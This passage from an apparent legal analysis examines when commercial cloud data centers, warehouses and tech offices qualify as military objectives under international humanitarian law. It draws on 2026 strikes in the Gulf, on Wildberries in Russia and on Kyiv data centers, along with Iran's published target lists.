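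After the second zone failed, customers could not start any new machines in the region, although the third zone still had working machines and software already running there should have been safe. The storage service returned errors at a high rate, and AWS advised customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. An army with first claim on every surviving chip might still have been unable to load its files. In a real region, the military loss could therefore begin when the second zone fails, even if the surviving zone has five times the capacity that the armed forces need.

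TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says that the "simultaneous" strikes broke standard recovery plans, which rely on the other zones when one fails. According to AWS's log, the failures began many hours apart, so the plans broke because the second failure came before anyone had repaired the first. An attacker can therefore disable every zone without hitting them all at once, as long as it hits them faster than the provider can rebuild.

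Moving work also took time when only one zone had failed. Customers who tried to set up replacement machines in the healthy zones ran into errors when they assigned network addresses, and AWS did not confirm a fix until more than 13 hours after the strike. Because demand rose, some customers had to wait longer for machines or choose a different type. Customers who had not prepared had a harder time than RUSI suggests when it writes that work in the cloud can move "more or less" seamlessly.

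### Whether a small advantage is enough

Klonowska and Schmitt apply their position on backups to stored data. They write that striking one data center gives the attacker a definite advantage even if other centers hold copies of every file, though the advantage is limited because the enemy can use those copies. They expect the small size of the gain to matter later, when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm under the rule of proportionality.

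There is a good argument that having spares does not protect a target. Suppose three bridges cross a river and the enemy's army needs only one. If the two spare bridges protected the third, the same reasoning would protect each bridge in turn, and the attacker could never lawfully start destroying them. Few lawyers would accept that. But the argument depends on the attacker having a plan to destroy all three, because the attacker can then point to what the whole operation will achieve. The United Kingdom took this approach to proportionality when it joined the Protocol, declaring that "military advantage" means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole. An attacker with one drone and no plan for the other bridges cannot use this argument.

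Spare computing differs from spare ammunition because nobody can save an idle hour on a chip for later. If an army has fifty ammunition depots, nobody doubts that each is a military objective, even though the army can do without any one of them. It will eventually fire the shells in all fifty, so every depot it loses means fewer shells. In the original three-zone example, the army uses 20 of 300 units of computing and will never need the rest, so destroying 100 units leaves it with the same computing it had before.

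Klonowska and Schmitt's argument is stronger when the backup is slow or the army will soon need more computing capacity, because the attacker can then say what the enemy will be unable to do. A system that takes ten minutes to restart elsewhere is redundant by commercial standards, but if the attacker's troops are crossing a river during those ten minutes, the interruption could save many of their lives. An army that uses 20 units today might need 250 for an offensive next week, but would have at most 200 if it lost one zone. The US manual does not require the advantage to be immediate.

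Without such a limit, the second part of the test would exclude almost nothing. Every object an army uses adds something to its reserves, so every object that makes an effective contribution would also offer a definite advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt come close to saying so when they write that "any reliance" on the Gulf data centers for regional operations would satisfy the requirement. Their claim is hard to reconcile with their own remark that the second part is the particularly significant one. It also implies that the advantage follows almost automatically from the contribution, a view that Gill and colleagues rejected.

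Klonowska and Schmitt could answer that their reading excludes some objects, such as a cluster that has finished training a military model and has no further military work, but that cluster already fails the first part of the test. Their better answer is proportionality, since a tiny advantage can justify only a little civilian harm. This rule gives real protection when a school bus is on a bridge, but it may give little to a data center because, as they explain, lawyers have not settled whether losing a computer service counts as harm when nobody suffers physically. If it doesn't, the 40 units that civilians lose in the example count for nothing, and even a trivial advantage would outweigh them.

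The US manual's word "perceptible" suggests a stricter reading that attackers could still apply. They would have to name a military task that the strike is likely to stop, slow down or make riskier, and say roughly for how long. A general wish to leave the enemy with fewer servers would not be enough. Attackers would need good reason to expect the effect, but not complete knowledge of the enemy's backups.

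Suppose an army had been running its planning software in all three of Amazon's UAE zones, though no public evidence suggests this. On this reading, the drone that hit the first zone on March 1 brought no definite advantage unless Iran had reason to expect the strike to delay the army's work or already planned to hit another zone. By the next morning the army would have lost its safety margin, and a strike on the second zone could have cut it off from its files. In Bahrain, the first attack could instead have made a later strike less useful. AWS began urging customers to leave after the damage in March, and most had gone before the second zone failed in April. An attacker who knew in March that an army was using the Bahrain region would have needed to check again before striking in April, because the first attack had given the army a reason to move.

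## Whether the object is a server, a building, a network or a company

Cloud computing can make it hard to say which object an attacker is testing against Article 52(2). In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I attack?"), the Swedish army captain Sävland (2026) imagines a brigade in the far north of Scandinavia that traces enemy activity to a digital service. The service combines sensor data and passes the results to the enemy's commanders. It runs in a commercial cloud, where its computing can move between servers that also carry civilian services. The brigade's staff cannot say whether their target is one server, several servers or the whole data center.

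### One workload at five sizes

Suppose an army uses a commercial cloud to identify vehicles in drone video. Its software runs in 500 virtual machines, each on a different server that also hosts three virtual machines for civilian customers. All 500 servers are in one building, which holds 10,000 servers in total. The building is one of twelve of the same size in a cloud region, and the company owns thirty such regions. The work is close enough to the fighting to count as an effective contribution on any reading, but the result of the test still depends on how large an object it is applied to.

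| Object tested | Share that does the army's work | Military objective? |
|---|---|---|
| One virtual machine | All of it | Disputed, because states disagree on whether software can be an object |
| One server | One virtual machine in four | Only if losing this server would hinder the army |
| The building | 500 of 10,000 servers | Yes on the prevailing view, if its loss would hinder the army |
| The region | 500 of 120,000 servers | No, because each building needs its own assessment |
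| The company | 500 of 3.6 million servers | No, because a company is not an object |

The virtual machine would be the ideal target because only the army uses it. In its 2019 position, which CCDCOE reprints, France accepts that "processes or flows which constitute a service" may be a military objective, and that wording seems to cover a virtual machine. A state that limits "objects" to tangible things would have to assess whether the server is a military objective instead.

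Everyone agrees that a server is an object, and having three civilian customers does not protect it from attack. If one of the 500 servers fails, the provider's software will normally restart the lost virtual machine elsewhere, with little effect on the army. The server then meets the first part of the test but not the second. Destroying the building would stop all 500 servers at once, which would give the attacker a clearer military advantage but also destroy far more civilian property.

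An attacker who could freely choose the size of the object could easily satisfy the test for a military objective. It could describe the target as 500 servers when asked whether it was military, and as a building when asked what the strike would achieve. The law therefore needs a way to define the object before anyone applies the test.

### When an army uses part of a building

Most lawyers treat the whole physical structure as the object. The International Law Association's study group concluded in 2017 that once the use of an object meets the definition of a military objective, "the entire object becomes a lawful target". Klonowska and Schmitt quote this in their Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes and apply it to data centers. They write that if armed forces were using Amazon's sites in the required way, each building and the servers in it formed a military objective.

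The US manual's wording goes further. Articles of War's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) quotes its statement that "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives". Without some limit, this would make a city a military objective because it contains a barracks, and a cloud region one because an army uses one of its buildings. That would worsen the blurring of civilian and military that Hathaway and colleagues criticize in dual-use targeting. The statement makes sense only if the containing object is a single structure.

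Schmitt's July primer for Just Security uses a fuel depot and a warehouse to show how much of a site counts as one object. If an army stores fuel in some of the depot's tanks, only those tanks can be military objectives, even though people call the whole site a depot. If the army keeps equipment in one corner of a large warehouse, the entire warehouse is a military objective under the majority view. A data center campus with several separate halls resembles the depot, while each hall resembles the warehouse. Cables between the halls should not make them one object, because Schmitt's 2021 article for the Lieber Institute treats two adjacent buildings as separate even if a tunnel or covered walkway joins them.

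The halls may share a substation, which is a separate object. If the substation powers the military hall, it may itself qualify as a military objective. Destroying it would also cut power to the civilian halls, so housing civilian customers in separate halls protects them less than it appears to on a site plan.

A minority view, which Schmitt shares, allows the object to be smaller than a whole building. He explained this view after Israel destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza in May 2021. The twelve-story building contained civilian apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas occupied several floors and that Israeli forces could not bring down those floors alone. If Israel's account was true, Schmitt would accept the whole tower as the military objective. If Israel could have identified and struck only the floors in military use, he would treat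 the others as civilian objects.

When Schmitt proposed this reading, he knew of no state that had adopted it. Technologically advanced armed forces have reason to dislike it, since it would restrict them more than it would restrict an enemy with cruder weapons. It is also odd for a building's legal status to depend on who is attacking it. Schmitt replies that IHL already requires more of forces with greater capabilities, and that lawyers would now consider some bombs indiscriminate even though they passed as accurate in the 1950s.

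His reading would seldom change the result for explosive attacks on data centers. Klonowska and Schmitt think a physical strike is unlikely to damage one server without affecting others in the building, partly because of the risk of fire. The reading could matter if the army's 500 servers stood in their own wing and the attacker knew which wing.

### How to count the civilian servers

In the example, 500 of the building's 10,000 servers do military work. If the building is a military objective, the attacker must still apply the rule of proportionality, and states disagree about whether the other 9,500 servers count in that assessment.

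The United States and Israel leave the 9,500 servers out of the proportionality assessment. They regard the whole building as a military objective, so no part of it is a civilian object, and proportionality concerns only civilians and civilian objects. Denmark's 2020 manual takes the same legal position on objects that an attacker cannot divide, but it instructs Danish forces, as a matter of policy, to count the civilian share when it has "particular and direct importance" to protected persons. According to Schmitt's 2021 article, Israeli military lawyers say that their forces try to spare the parts of a building not in military use, which they also regard as policy rather than law.

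The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the fighting in the Middle East says attackers must consider the effect on "the civilian use of the object". They would have to weigh the loss of the 9,500 civilian servers against the military gain from stopping the other 500, and look for feasible ways to spare the civilian ones. No fixed percentage of civilian servers determines whether the attack is proportionate. If the 500 servers are directing artillery in a battle, it may be. The attack is much harder to defend if they are summarizing old reports and the army could resume the work elsewhere within an hour.

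Under both views, an attacker who expects to kill two night guards and damage a clinic next door must include those harms in the assessment. The attacker must also include foreseeable injury farther away, such as to hospital patients whose treatment depends on software in the building. The two views therefore differ most when a data center has few staff and no neighbors. Moffet and Travers observe that most data centers are in less populated industrial areas, where the American and Israeli view may require the attacker to weigh very little.

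The American and Israeli view fits the text better, since the same building cannot be both a military objective and a civilian object. Schmitt adds that the ICRC view gives armed forces an incentive to put their equipment in buildings full of civilians. But the ICRC has identified a real problem with the American and Israeli view, because a minor military use could remove the legal weight of everything else in the building. If the military used one server instead of 500, the civilian hardware would still carry no legal weight, though the attacker could also show less military advantage.

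Even the Israeli view might protect some of the servers. Schmitt reports that the Israeli armed forces treat damage to civilian furniture inside a targeted building as collateral damage. Klonowska and Schmitt treat the servers as part of the building because the servers are probably attached to it and connected to each other. But a technician can remove a server from its rack, which makes it more like furniture than part of the structure. If that comparison holds, the attacker would have to count damage to the 9,500 civilian servers as collateral damage, whatever the building's status.

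### The strikes on Wildberries

In his July primer, Schmitt writes that an attacker must assess the individual target, "not sectors, systems, industries, or networks". Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, shows how easily an attacker can neglect that rule.

On the night of July 17–18, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck Wildberries warehouses in Elektrostal, near Moscow, and Kotovsk, in the Tambov region, killing eight employees and injuring more than 70. President Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment". Schmitt, who wrote when these were the only two strikes, considered this a sufficient contribution to military action if Zelensky's claim was true. A warehouse that regularly passed components to military users would qualify as a military objective by use, but one that only stocked electronics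 nobody had yet bought for the armed forces would not, because it is speculative that a soldier would later order them.

By late August, drones had struck more than twenty Wildberries warehouses, and at least seven more people had died. One estimate put the loss by August 5 at 17 to 22 percent of the company's storage space. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's analysis that Ukraine was by then treating the company itself as the target. Zelensky called the strikes part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions". Governments impose sanctions on companies, banks and sectors, but Article 52(2) deals with objects. Ukrainian analysts close to the campaign also spoke of reducing the tax revenue that pays for Russia's war. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence said its hackers had disrupted the company's payments and customer service, which are unrelated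 to drone parts.

Khachatryan accepts that lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an integrated system together. The components of an air defense network depend on each other to perform a military function, while the Wildberries warehouses have only an owner in common. Earlier findings can still help an attacker judge the next warehouse. But Wildberries reportedly has about 200 major facilities, and an attacker would need a great deal of current evidence to establish a pattern that supported conclusions about all of them.

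Khachatryan's analysis is weakest on what Ukraine alleged. He writes that Ukraine never claimed that the Russian state bought supplies through the warehouses, only that the marketplace listed useful goods. But he also reports Zelensky's later statement that the centers helped supply the Russian military. Military use also doesn't depend on state purchasing. If volunteers order drone motors for a brigade and the parcels are waiting in a warehouse, equipment for the armed forces is passing through it, and he accepts that as military use.

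On the whole-object view, a few shelves of such parcels could satisfy the first part of the test for the entire 250,000-square-meter warehouse at Koledino. Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?* avoids this result by treating the share of weapons as decisive, so that an attacker could strike a warehouse full of them but not one where they were a negligible part of the stock. On the prevailing view, that share does not decide the warehouse's status, but the outcome may often be the same, because burning a few parcels brings little or no military advantage and cannot easily justify the deaths of warehouse workers.

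Evidence that one warehouse had a military use would not justify a strike on another, and a mixed motive can weigh against the attacker. Articles of War cites International Criminal Court judgments under which an attack can count as directed against civilians even if the operation also had a legitimate military target. If Ukraine chose a warehouse with no military use in order to damage Wildberries, the drone components at Elektrostal would not be a defense.

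### Iran's lists of sites and companies

Iran published several lists of technology targets in March 2026, and the later ones moved further from Article 52(2). The March 11 list from Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, covered about 30 locations. *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Tasnim selected most of them because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services across the Middle East. Tasnim listed only four, offices of Oracle, IBM and Google in Jerusalem, Tel Aviv and Abu Dhabi, for allegedly providing infrastructure to "military entities".

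The locations on a list can at least be objects, and Iran gave the right kind of reason for those four offices. But the computing seldom happens in an office. Its staff may sell cloud services to a defense ministry while the servers run in another city or country. The case for treating an office as a military objective would be stronger if its engineers were writing targeting software for an army, since that is weapons work. The list also included Nvidia's engineering center in Israel, but designing chips for general sale would not be enough to make it a military objective.

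Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (2026) quotes Tasnim as saying that as the war expands, "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets gradually widens". More objects may well become military objectives as a war grows, because more come into military use. But the war's expansion alone does not change the status of an office where people do the same work as before.

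Within a week the Guards had issued a graphic of sites linked to 15 American companies, including ExxonMobil, Lockheed Martin and Amazon's cloud division, according to Nation Thailand's *IRGC warns US companies of possible attacks, names 15 targets* (2026). Lockheed Martin makes weapons, so some of its factories would be military objectives in a war with the United States. That reasoning would not apply to a sales office it rents, and even less to the other fourteen companies.

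At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists Microsoft, Google and Palantir, as well as the bank JPMorgan and the carmaker Tesla. Amazon was not on the list, although Iran had already struck its data centers. The Guards said that from the evening of April 1, the companies should expect "the destruction of their relevant units" for every assassination in Iran (AFP, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens*).

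Khachatryan's reasoning applies even more clearly to this threat than to Wildberries. Zelensky had at least made a claim about what particular warehouses were doing, whereas the Guards made a claim about an industry when they said that American technology and AI companies were the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets. The Guards would strike in response to an assassination, and would select facilities by who owned them. If a particular data center was tracking people for American or Israeli forces, it could be a military objective whether or not its owner appeared on a list.

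The Guards also told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate. IHL requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Giving a warning does not make an office a lawful target, though it can reduce the harm from an attack that is lawful.

### Workloads that move between servers

Cloud software assigns each job to whichever suitable machine is free, and can move a virtual machine so that workers can repair the server it was running on. Some jobs stay on one server for months, while others last for minutes and run on a different server each time.

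As an extreme case, suppose the software chooses a fresh 500 of the building's 10,000 servers at random every hour for the army's work. Only 5 percent of the servers do that work at any one time, but the expected share that has done it at least once after *n* hours is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 51 percent after 14 hours, 71 percent after a day and about 98 percent after three days.

Nearly all the servers are civilian by present use. Whether they are military by purpose depends on how far ahead the attacker looks. A server now handling a bank's accounts has a 5 percent chance of doing military work in the next hour and a 98 percent chance of doing some within three days. The second figure is close to the "almost certainly" that Klonowska and Schmitt require. Still, destroying that one server would not affect the army, which needs 500 servers from the pool but can use any of them.

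When jobs move between servers in this way, the whole-object view becomes more convincing for a single building. An attacker who had to identify the servers in military use would always be working from an outdated list, while the building stays the same. The movement also creates a problem for the ICRC view as Klonowska and Schmitt describe it. They say the attacker must count any servers it can identify as solely dedicated to civilian use, but after three days almost none would qualify. The ICRC's broader wording avoids this problem because it refers to civilian use and not only to civilian hardware, and 95 percent of the computing still serves civilians however often the jobs move.

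The argument might extend to the whole region, since the provider can also move jobs between its twelve buildings. If the army's work rotates through all twelve on a regular schedule, each may remain a military objective between visits, as the buildings in Schmitt's airport exercise did. But the attacker would have to assess each building separately and expect a definite advantage from each strike or from a planned series. If the software could send the work to any building but always uses the same one, the other eleven are capable of doing the work but don't do it.

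The ability to move workloads between buildings cannot make those buildings one object, because that movement has no natural boundary. UNIDIR describes the free flow of workloads across borders as, in many respects, a defining feature of modern cloud architecture, so an object defined this way could extend into neutral countries. The ICRC regards sweeping or anticipatory classification of a whole electricity grid as unlawful, and the same objection applies to a cloud region. The best case for assessing a region together is one that a provider reserves for the armed forces, like Microsoft's two Defense Department regions. The buildings in such a region share a military function, as the parts of an air defense network do, although most of them would probably qualify as military objectives individually.

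León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that legality depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing for a party's military operations. A building is a practical unit for that assessment because it is small enough for intelligence staff to investigate and does not change whenever software reassigns a job.

### Separate targets and cyber operations

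Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol prohibits bombarding several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as if they were one when they lie in a town or a similar concentration of civilians or civilian objects. Suppose an army uses two halls on a campus, and three civilian halls stand between them. An attacker may aim at each of those two halls, subject to the other rules, but may not scatter rockets across the campus on the ground that it contains military targets.

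Moffet and Travers apply a related rule to the servers within a data center. They cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. They argue that a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center to damage its military servers is indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber tool. They extend this reasoning to bombs, which are even less precise.

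The cyber rule does not justify the same rule for bombs, because it prohibits ignoring an available narrower method, and a bomber may have no such method. On the prevailing view, the bomb is aimed at a specific military objective, the building. On Schmitt's minority reading, the building is a single objective precisely because the military servers cannot be struck alone. Moffet and Travers' concern about the civilian servers fits better under proportionality, provided the attacker counts them, as the ICRC does.

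Cyber operations expose a weakness in the whole-object view. Suppose hackers can disable any server in the building. If the entire building is a lawful target, the view does not obviously prohibit them from destroying a hospital's servers while leaving the army's running. This problem rarely arises with bombs, which tend to destroy everything in the building together. For a cyber operation, it makes more sense to treat the server as the object, or the virtual machine if software can be an object. The Tallinn rule rests on the same assumption and would make no sense if the data center were always indivisible.

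Many operations of this kind may not be attacks. Most of the Tallinn experts would treat a loss of functionality as damage, though some of them would do so only if the equipment needed repair or replacement, according to the Lieber Institute's analysis. The disruption of Wildberries' payments left the company's systems intact and was resolved within days, and Khachatryan concludes that it was not an attack on any reading. Shutting down the army's 500 virtual machines until someone restarts them would probably not be an attack either. If the hackers corrupted the servers so badly that the provider had to replace them, that would be an attack, and the servers would be its objects.

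A cyber option can also affect a commander who would prefer to bomb. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that, on the ICRC view, the commander must consider whether hackers could cut off the army's access or disable specific servers. Schmitt's own reading could restrict the commander more. If the attacker could strike the military servers separately, the 9,500 others would stay civilian objects, and destroying the whole building would be indiscriminate. On the American and Israeli view, the commander has no duty to protect the civilian servers but may still have to choose the cyber operation to spare the people inside. None of these views requires a commander to choose a cyber operation that would not achieve the military purpose, for example if the army can restart its software in ten minutes and the attacker needs to stop it for a week.

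## Doubt, evidence and the strikes on data centers in Kyiv

An attacker who treats a building as the object of attack must still find out what happens inside it. In September 2026, Russia began bombing data centers in Kyiv one after another, and its Defense Ministry gave military reasons for many of the strikes. Whether the strikes were lawful depends on how the buildings were being used and on what Russian commanders had good grounds to believe before they fired.

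### The presumption of civilian status

Article 52(3) of the Protocol covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as homes, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it is not. The rule binds Russia and Ukraine by treaty.

The treaty's list gives only examples, so a commercial data center that serves banks and shops can benefit from the presumption. One that Microsoft reserves for the US Defense Department probably cannot, because it is not normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The presumption also covers only doubt about present use, not doubt about whether an army will move in next month or whether a strike would hinder that army. Other rules address those doubts. The military advantage must be definite, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible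 to verify that the target is a military objective. Buzatu (2026) concludes in *Bombing Clouds* that an attacker without enough information has to treat the facility as civilian.

States outside the Protocol have to follow the presumption only if it is customary law. In their Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes, Klonowska and Schmitt call that "the prevailing view", but the United States disagreed for decades. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon objected that the presumption shifts the burden of establishing an object's use from the defender, who knows the facts, to the attacker, who does not. The US Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption until the Pentagon revised the manual in 2023.

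Commanders must now "presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. This presumption is broader than the one in Article 52(3), because it applies to every kind of object and to every ground for attacking one. But "indicates" sets no level of proof, so information can indicate that an army uses a building and still leave a great deal of doubt.

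The Pentagon's old objection is stronger for cloud data centers than for most objects, because an army can hide its work among civilian data such as bank records and benefit from the attacker's uncertainty. But the opposite rule would be worse. The operator of a data center would have to prove that none of its customers was doing military work, which it cannot do if it cannot read their files.

### How sure an attacker must be

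Doubt ranges from speculation to near certainty, and no army could fight if it had to wait for certainty. For the minimum certainty an attack requires, Klonowska and Schmitt cite the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom a United Nations tribunal convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. They cite the appeals judgment for the rule that an attack with insufficient certainty is unlawful because it is indiscriminate, and the trial judgment for the point that commanders must assess military advantage case by case. They do not derive a percentage from either.

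Doubt about whether a building is a military objective counts against attacking it, but at a criminal trial the accused officer gets the benefit of the doubt, because the prosecution must prove guilt. If nobody can establish what a data center was being used for, a court may be unable to convict anyone for attacking it, even though the attack may have been unlawful.

Klonowska and Schmitt believe that the acceptable amount of doubt varies with the stakes. They list the value of the effect the attacker wants, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target. This makes sense up to a point. If a data center appears to be guiding missiles that are about to hit a city, the attacker cannot spend a week confirming it, but there is time to check if the data center appears to hold an archive of old reports.

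They offer no formula, but a simple one shows why the approach needs a limit. Let *p* be the probability that the building is a military objective, *G* the gain from destroying it if it is, and *H* the harm if it is not. An attacker who only compared expected gain with expected harm would strike whenever *p* exceeded *H*/(*G* + *H*). If the harm is four times the gain, the attacker needs to be more than 80 percent sure. But if the gain is nine times the harm, the attacker could bomb a building that is almost 90 percent likely to be civilian, which would defeat any presumption of civilian status. High stakes can reasonably lower the required certainty, but the attacker must still believe, on real evidence, that the building is a military objective.

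The approach also gives less protection to buildings with few people in them, such as many data centers. But several of the Kyiv sites were in office buildings, where a mistake could kill people who had nothing to do with computing. On Klonowska and Schmitt's view, Russia therefore needed better evidence to strike them than it would have needed for an isolated server farm.

### The strikes

Russia had hit Ukrainian communications before. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions a July strike on one of Kyiv's key data centers and damage in early September to buildings of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecom operator. On September 17, the Russian Defense Ministry said that its forces had hit De Novo, a large Kyiv data center, because it ran server equipment used for military purposes, according to AiF's *Минобороны сообщило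 о поражении дата-центра в Киеве, используемого ВСУ* (2026) ("Defense Ministry reports hitting a Kyiv data center used by Ukraine's armed forces").

The most intense period began on September 23, when drones damaged data centers and telecom equipment across the city. Ukraine's digital ministry said about 100,000 households had internet problems. Russia's Defense Ministry named two targets, New-Telco and United DC. Sputnik's *Russia Hits Key Internet Traffic Facilities of Ukraine Defense Ministry in Kiev* (2026) reports that the Russian ministry described New-Telco as a key internet traffic facility of the Ukrainian Defense Ministry. The Russian ministry also said United DC processed and transmitted data for Ukraine's special services and handled their international communications, according to Мулько (2026), in *Российская армия нанесла удары по data-центрам в Киеве, сообщили в МО РФ* ("The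 Russian army struck data centers in Kyiv, the Defense Ministry said"). The Russian state owns both Sputnik and Vesti, which published the second report, so these reports are evidence of what the ministry said, not of how the buildings were used. When Antoniuk wrote a day later, Ukrainian authorities had not confirmed that Russia hit either site.

Overnight, further strikes destroyed equipment belonging to the web-hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost, according to NV's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). CityHost kept its machines in one of Kyiv's data centers, and several internet providers also lost equipment in data centers, so the companies affected were not necessarily the targets.

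On September 25, Russia hit an office building that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. The ministry said the center processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). A strike the next day shut down a Cosmonova data center in another office building and interrupted several television channels. That day the ministry made the same claim about data centers in general, saying that they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

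The ministry then changed its emphasis. On September 27, it said that data centers of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar had provided high-speed internet to Ukraine's forces and that the strikes had forced military personnel into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). It also posted a picture of a drone with that phrase and the comment "Mandatory!" Three days later, it announced another strike on De Novo, which it now called one of the main points for exchanging military internet traffic, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

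Between September 23 and October 8, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies, some of them more than once, according to Meduza's report on the first Ukrainian strike on Yandex. On October 6, Omega Telecom announced that its center had stopped operating (NV's *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes* (2026)). On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center, which the company said it could not restore, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

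### Whether Russia's reasons would meet the test

The table takes each of the ministry's statements as true and applies both parts of the Article 52(2) test.

| Site and date | Ministry's reason | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Novo, September 17 | Servers used for military purposes | Unclear, because the ministry named no task | Unclear |
| New-Telco, September 23 | Defense Ministry's internet traffic | Yes, if it included operational messages | Only if the traffic could not easily take another route |
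| United DC, September 23 | Special services' data and foreign communications | Yes for military intelligence, no for ordinary police work | Depends on copies and other connections |
| Datagroup, September 25 | Processing and transmitting military intelligence | Yes | Depends on backups |
| Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, September 27 | High-speed internet for the armed forces | Yes for command and drones, no for soldiers' private use | Depends on other connections |
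| De Novo, September 30 | Exchange of military internet traffic | Same as New-Telco | Same as New-Telco |

On its face, the claim about Datagroup is the strongest of these, since processing intelligence is one of the clearest military uses of a data center. Datagroup said that all its services kept running from backup sites after the September 25 strike. The legal test is what military advantage Russia could expect beforehand, so this outcome does not settle the question. But if Russian planners knew that the backups would take over at once, they would have had trouble naming a military task that the strike would delay.

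Internet traffic is a weaker reason. An exchange is a building where separate networks connect and pass data to each other. A defense ministry's traffic includes orders to troops, but also job advertisements and pension forms. Even if the orders went through New-Telco, the second part of the test would be hard to meet, because internet traffic can usually take another path.

The Kyiv outages show that rerouting can take time. The provider Utels needed about two hours to reconnect most of its customers after its core equipment lost power. An army that loses its communications for two hours during an assault gives its enemy a real advantage. Russia would have needed some reason to expect such an interruption.

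"Special services" is too vague to assess. Ukraine's Security Service carries out drone attacks on Russia, but it also investigates corruption and fraud. "High-speed internet" is similarly vague, because it could mean a line that carries drone video to a brigade headquarters, which contributes to military action, or one that soldiers use to watch films, which does not. The "digital detox" posts suggest that the ministry did not care much about the difference, but they are jokes on social media and therefore poor evidence of what targeting staff knew.

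The general statement of September 26 cannot justify any particular strike, because each data center needs its own assessment. The reasons given for De Novo were specific to it, but they changed within two weeks. Both the first reason and the later one could be true, since one building can hold military servers and an exchange. But the first only repeats the legal conclusion, and the second is about a different function.

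The reported statements mention no evidence, such as documents, intercepted messages or the name of a Ukrainian unit. Antoniuk wrote that the claims about New-Telco and United DC could not be verified independently. Without public proof, outsiders have little reason to accept the claims. Russia may still have had evidence, because IHL does not require an attacker to publish its intelligence before or after a strike.

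The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, instead thinks that Russia intensified the strikes to weaken Ukraine's economy after battlefield setbacks, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). An economic motive would not make a real military objective civilian, but it would give the ministry a reason to describe ordinary data centers as military ones.

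Ukraine's replies do not establish the facts either. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha called the sites "critical civilian infrastructure" and said that people need the internet to receive warnings of incoming missiles. This civilian use matters for proportionality, but it does not rule out a military use. Sybiha also said that the infrastructure was not a military target, but he did not discuss individual buildings. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said that all infrastructure was at risk and that the staff of the supreme commander-in-chief had discussed protecting data centers. Discussing their protection does not prove that the military used them, just as Russia's plan to protect Yandex's sites did not prove military use there.

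The operators mostly described damage and repairs. For example, MiroHost's founder said that the strike had affected only the company's Ukrainian infrastructure and that about 95 percent of its clients operated outside the country. An operator with a military customer would have good reason not to say so during a war, and some operators may not know whether any of their customers are military.

### Why military use of a cloud is hard to see

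Most data crossing the internet is encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it. Someone who taps the cable can usually see where a message is going, when it was sent and how large it is, but not what it contains, so a request to plan an artillery barrage can look much like a civilian one.

The address may not reveal much either. It often belongs to a shared entry point, where the provider's software passes the request to a free machine, perhaps in another building. Buzatu points out that commercial providers can change these paths according to demand and speed, and that outsiders cannot easily follow individual packets of data.

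Even the provider may know little about what its machines are used for. It can see which account rents which machines and how much computing the account uses. But customers can encrypt their files with keys that the provider does not hold, and some chips keep data encrypted while they work on it. An army can also rent machines through a contractor that the provider does not connect with it. Google executives worried that they could not tell how Israel's military was using their cloud, and for these reasons the worry was realistic.

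AI services are a partial exception. A company that runs a language model for the public normally has to process each question in readable form, and it may keep records to detect misuse. It could notice that one customer keeps submitting intercepted radio messages. If the army runs the model on its own classified network, the developer may see nothing.

### What different kinds of evidence prove

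An attacker has to establish both that the enemy is doing military work on a cloud and that the work runs in a particular building. Strong evidence for one of these can be nearly useless for establishing the other.

Suppose an army buys planning software from a cloud company that runs it in only one of its 40 data centers. The contract shows that the company agreed to provide the service, but without more information, each data center has only a 1 in 40 chance of being the one running the software.

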